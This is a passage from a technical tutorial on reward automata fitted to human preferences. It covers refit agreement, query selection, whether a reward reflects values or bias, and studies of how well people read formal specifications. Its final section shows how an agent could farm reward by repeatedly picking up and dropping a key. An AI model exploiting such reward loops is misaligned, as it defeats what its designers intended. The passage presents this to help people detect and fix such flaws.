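| Transition | Destination in the best fit | Share of refits that agree |
|---|---|---|
| k from "no key" | "has key" | over 99% |
| d from "has key" | "has key" | 70% |
| d from "no key" | undetermined | not tested |
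| k from "has key" | undetermined | not tested |

The first transition is well supported. The second is a reasonable guess, and a reader should see the 70% beside it. The comparisons do not test the last two, because no word continues after using them. A search that chooses self-loops by default would still give them the same destinations in every refit, so the engineer has to mark untested transitions separately.

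If each person answered several questions, the engineer should compute the percentages by resampling people instead of single answers, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. In larger machines, the state numbers may also change between refits, and then it is easier to count how often two beginnings of words, such as k and kd, lead to the same state.

Disagreement between refits also helps in choosing the next question. Shehab and colleagues' 2026 algorithm looks for pairs of trajectories that about half of the candidate machines send to the same state. In a warehouse task, more than 150,000 machines fitted the shortest histories. Using samples of 100 candidates, the algorithm found the true machine, up to renaming, in all 15 trials. Random queries did not do so, even with much longer histories. The algorithm's queries reveal the agent's policy exactly, so noisy human answers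 would narrow the candidates more slowly. In the example above, the obvious next step is to collect more answers about kdd and kdk.

### Values and habits of judgement

A state can recur in every refit and still misrepresent what people want. Suppose people value every coin equally, but a recording seems better to them if it ends with a coin. Write c for a coin and s for an ordinary step, and let the good ending add 0.5 to a word's score. A two-state automaton fits this exactly:

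| Current state | On reading c | On reading s |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary (start) | move to "just had a coin", pay 1.5 | stay, pay 0 |
| just had a coin | stay, pay 1 | move to "ordinary", pay −0.5 |

The return is 1.5 for sc and 1 for cs, so with β = 1 the machine predicts that 62% of people prefer the later coin. The −0.5 for an ordinary step after a coin only cancels the bonus when the coin is not the last event, though someone reading the table might conclude that people dislike that step.

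To test whether people value a good ending or just remember it better, one group could watch recordings of the trajectories while another reads timelines of the same events. Collecting more answers in a single format would not settle the question. If people prefer sc 62% of the time with recordings and 50% with timelines, the automaton's second state probably reflects memory or attention. Detecting this difference reliably takes about 250 answers in each group. The test is imperfect because a timeline may encourage people to count events and overlook something they value.

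This example also suggests that a readable reward is easier to correct. Once the engineer decides that the bonus is a bias, they can remove it by setting both coin rewards to 1 and the −0.5 to 0. The same correction in a neural network would require new training data or a new training objective.

### Can readers predict the scores?

The least tested premise is that a person can learn from reading the automaton. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 claiming that temporal logic, a family of languages for stating requirements over time, is interpretable. Of the 25 relevant papers, three cited social science in support, and none tested the claim on people other than its authors.

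Their own experiment had 62 participants, 13 of whom said they were familiar with formal methods. Each saw 30 cases from a capture-the-flag game on a grid, with a specification of how the blue team may move. Participants had to decide whether every permitted plan would win, whether some permitted plan could lose, or whether no plan was possible. The specifications appeared as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees.

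Participants were right in 45% of cases on average (standard deviation 20 percentage points), compared with 33% for guessing among three answers. No format led to significantly better accuracy than the others, although participants tended to prefer the text. Participants familiar with formal methods did better, but they were as confident when wrong as when right. Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which matter most in a safety check.

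Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried to improve these results by making readers work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. One group only gave answers. A second had to draw three winning trajectories before calling a specification valid, or one losing trajectory before calling it invalid. A third did the same and was also told whether its trajectories met the specification. Average accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the groups did not differ significantly. Guessing would give 50%, so this is not clearly better than the earlier result.

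These tasks may have been harder than reading a transition table, because participants had to consider every plan that a specification allows, whereas a reader can follow one word through an automaton. Siu and colleagues found some support for this when they reanalysed an earlier study by Greenman and others, in which students and researchers checked single sequences against a formula. Accuracy was higher in that study, but its participants already knew the logic and had only two answers to choose from. Following single words is also not enough to predict what an agent will do, because the agent searches many possible words for the one with the highest return, which makes prediction more like the harder tasks.

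Studies of other reward explanations offer limited guidance. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, gave 124 people different explanations of an agent in a simple strategy game. One kind used bars to show the types of future reward the agent expected, and another highlighted the parts of the screen it focused on. Only the two together significantly improved people's understanding compared with no explanation. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) reviews several such studies, which used measures such as how well people predicted an agent's actions or picked out its best trajectory. It finds no comprehensive way to measure whether someone understands a reward function. Bewley and Lecue rely on case studies to show the benefits of reading their trees.

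None of these experiments used an automaton learned from preferences, and no published study appears to have done so. A useful study would ask readers to choose the higher-scoring of two new words, estimate the difference in score, and describe the behaviour that would earn the most reward. Some of the automata should contain deliberate faults, because readers who approve everything would otherwise seem accurate. Siu and colleagues also suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, with example trajectories shown beside each one. Having to choose may reduce people's tendency to approve.

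### What a program can check

A program can find some faults without relying on a reader to notice them. It can find unreachable states by following all transitions from the start state, and entries with no evidence by counting how often the training words use each transition. It can also look for states from which the agent can never earn a positive reward again, and for cycles that an agent could repeat to keep gaining reward.

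A cycle is a sequence of transitions that returns to the state where it began. If its rewards add up to more than zero, an agent gains by going round it again. Take a version of the key task with a third symbol, x, for dropping the key:

| Current state | On reading k | On reading x | On reading d |
|---|---|---|---|
| no key (start) | move to "has key", pay 0.4 | stay, pay 0 | stay, pay 0 |
| has key | stay, pay 0 | move to "no key", pay −0.1 | move to "done", pay 1 |
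| done | stay, pay 0 | stay, pay 0 | stay, pay 0 |

An agent can collect extra reward by repeatedly picking up the key and dropping it, although each entry looks sensible on its own. Picking up the key is progress, dropping it is a small mistake, and the door is the goal. But picking up the key and then dropping it (kx) gives a reward of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and returns the machine to its start state. The intended word, kd, has a return of 1.4, while an agent with 20 steps can repeat kx nine times before finishing with kd, for a return of 4.1.

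The Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can detect cycles with positive total reward if the program first reverses the sign of every reward. The number of steps grows with the number of states times the number of transitions, so each check takes about 9,000 steps for 55 states and three symbols. The automaton may contain cycles that the environment does not allow, for example if the agent has no way to drop a key. Combining the automaton with a model of the environment excludes these cycles.

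Cycle totals are also more reliable than single rewards in one respect, because potentials cancel around any cycle. However, adding a constant to every reward still changes the total. Subtracting 0.2 from each transition turns the total of 0.3 into −0.1, so the check requires comparisons between words of different lengths to determine the constant. If the total's standard error is 0.4, about 77% of refits on resampled data will have a profitable cycle, and the engineer should also report that share.

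A profitable cycle may be what people want. The original key-and-door machine has one, because it gives a reward of 1 for every further door after the key. To test the key-dropping cycle, the engineer can compute the highest-scoring word of 20 symbols and ask people to compare it with kd. With β = 1, the automaton predicts that 94% will prefer the 20-symbol word, which has nine dropped keys. If most people choose kd, the engineer can include their answers in the next fit. Zhou and Li's inequality for picking up and dropping a key would also rule out this cycle, and because it is linear, the penalised logistic fit would still have a single maximum.
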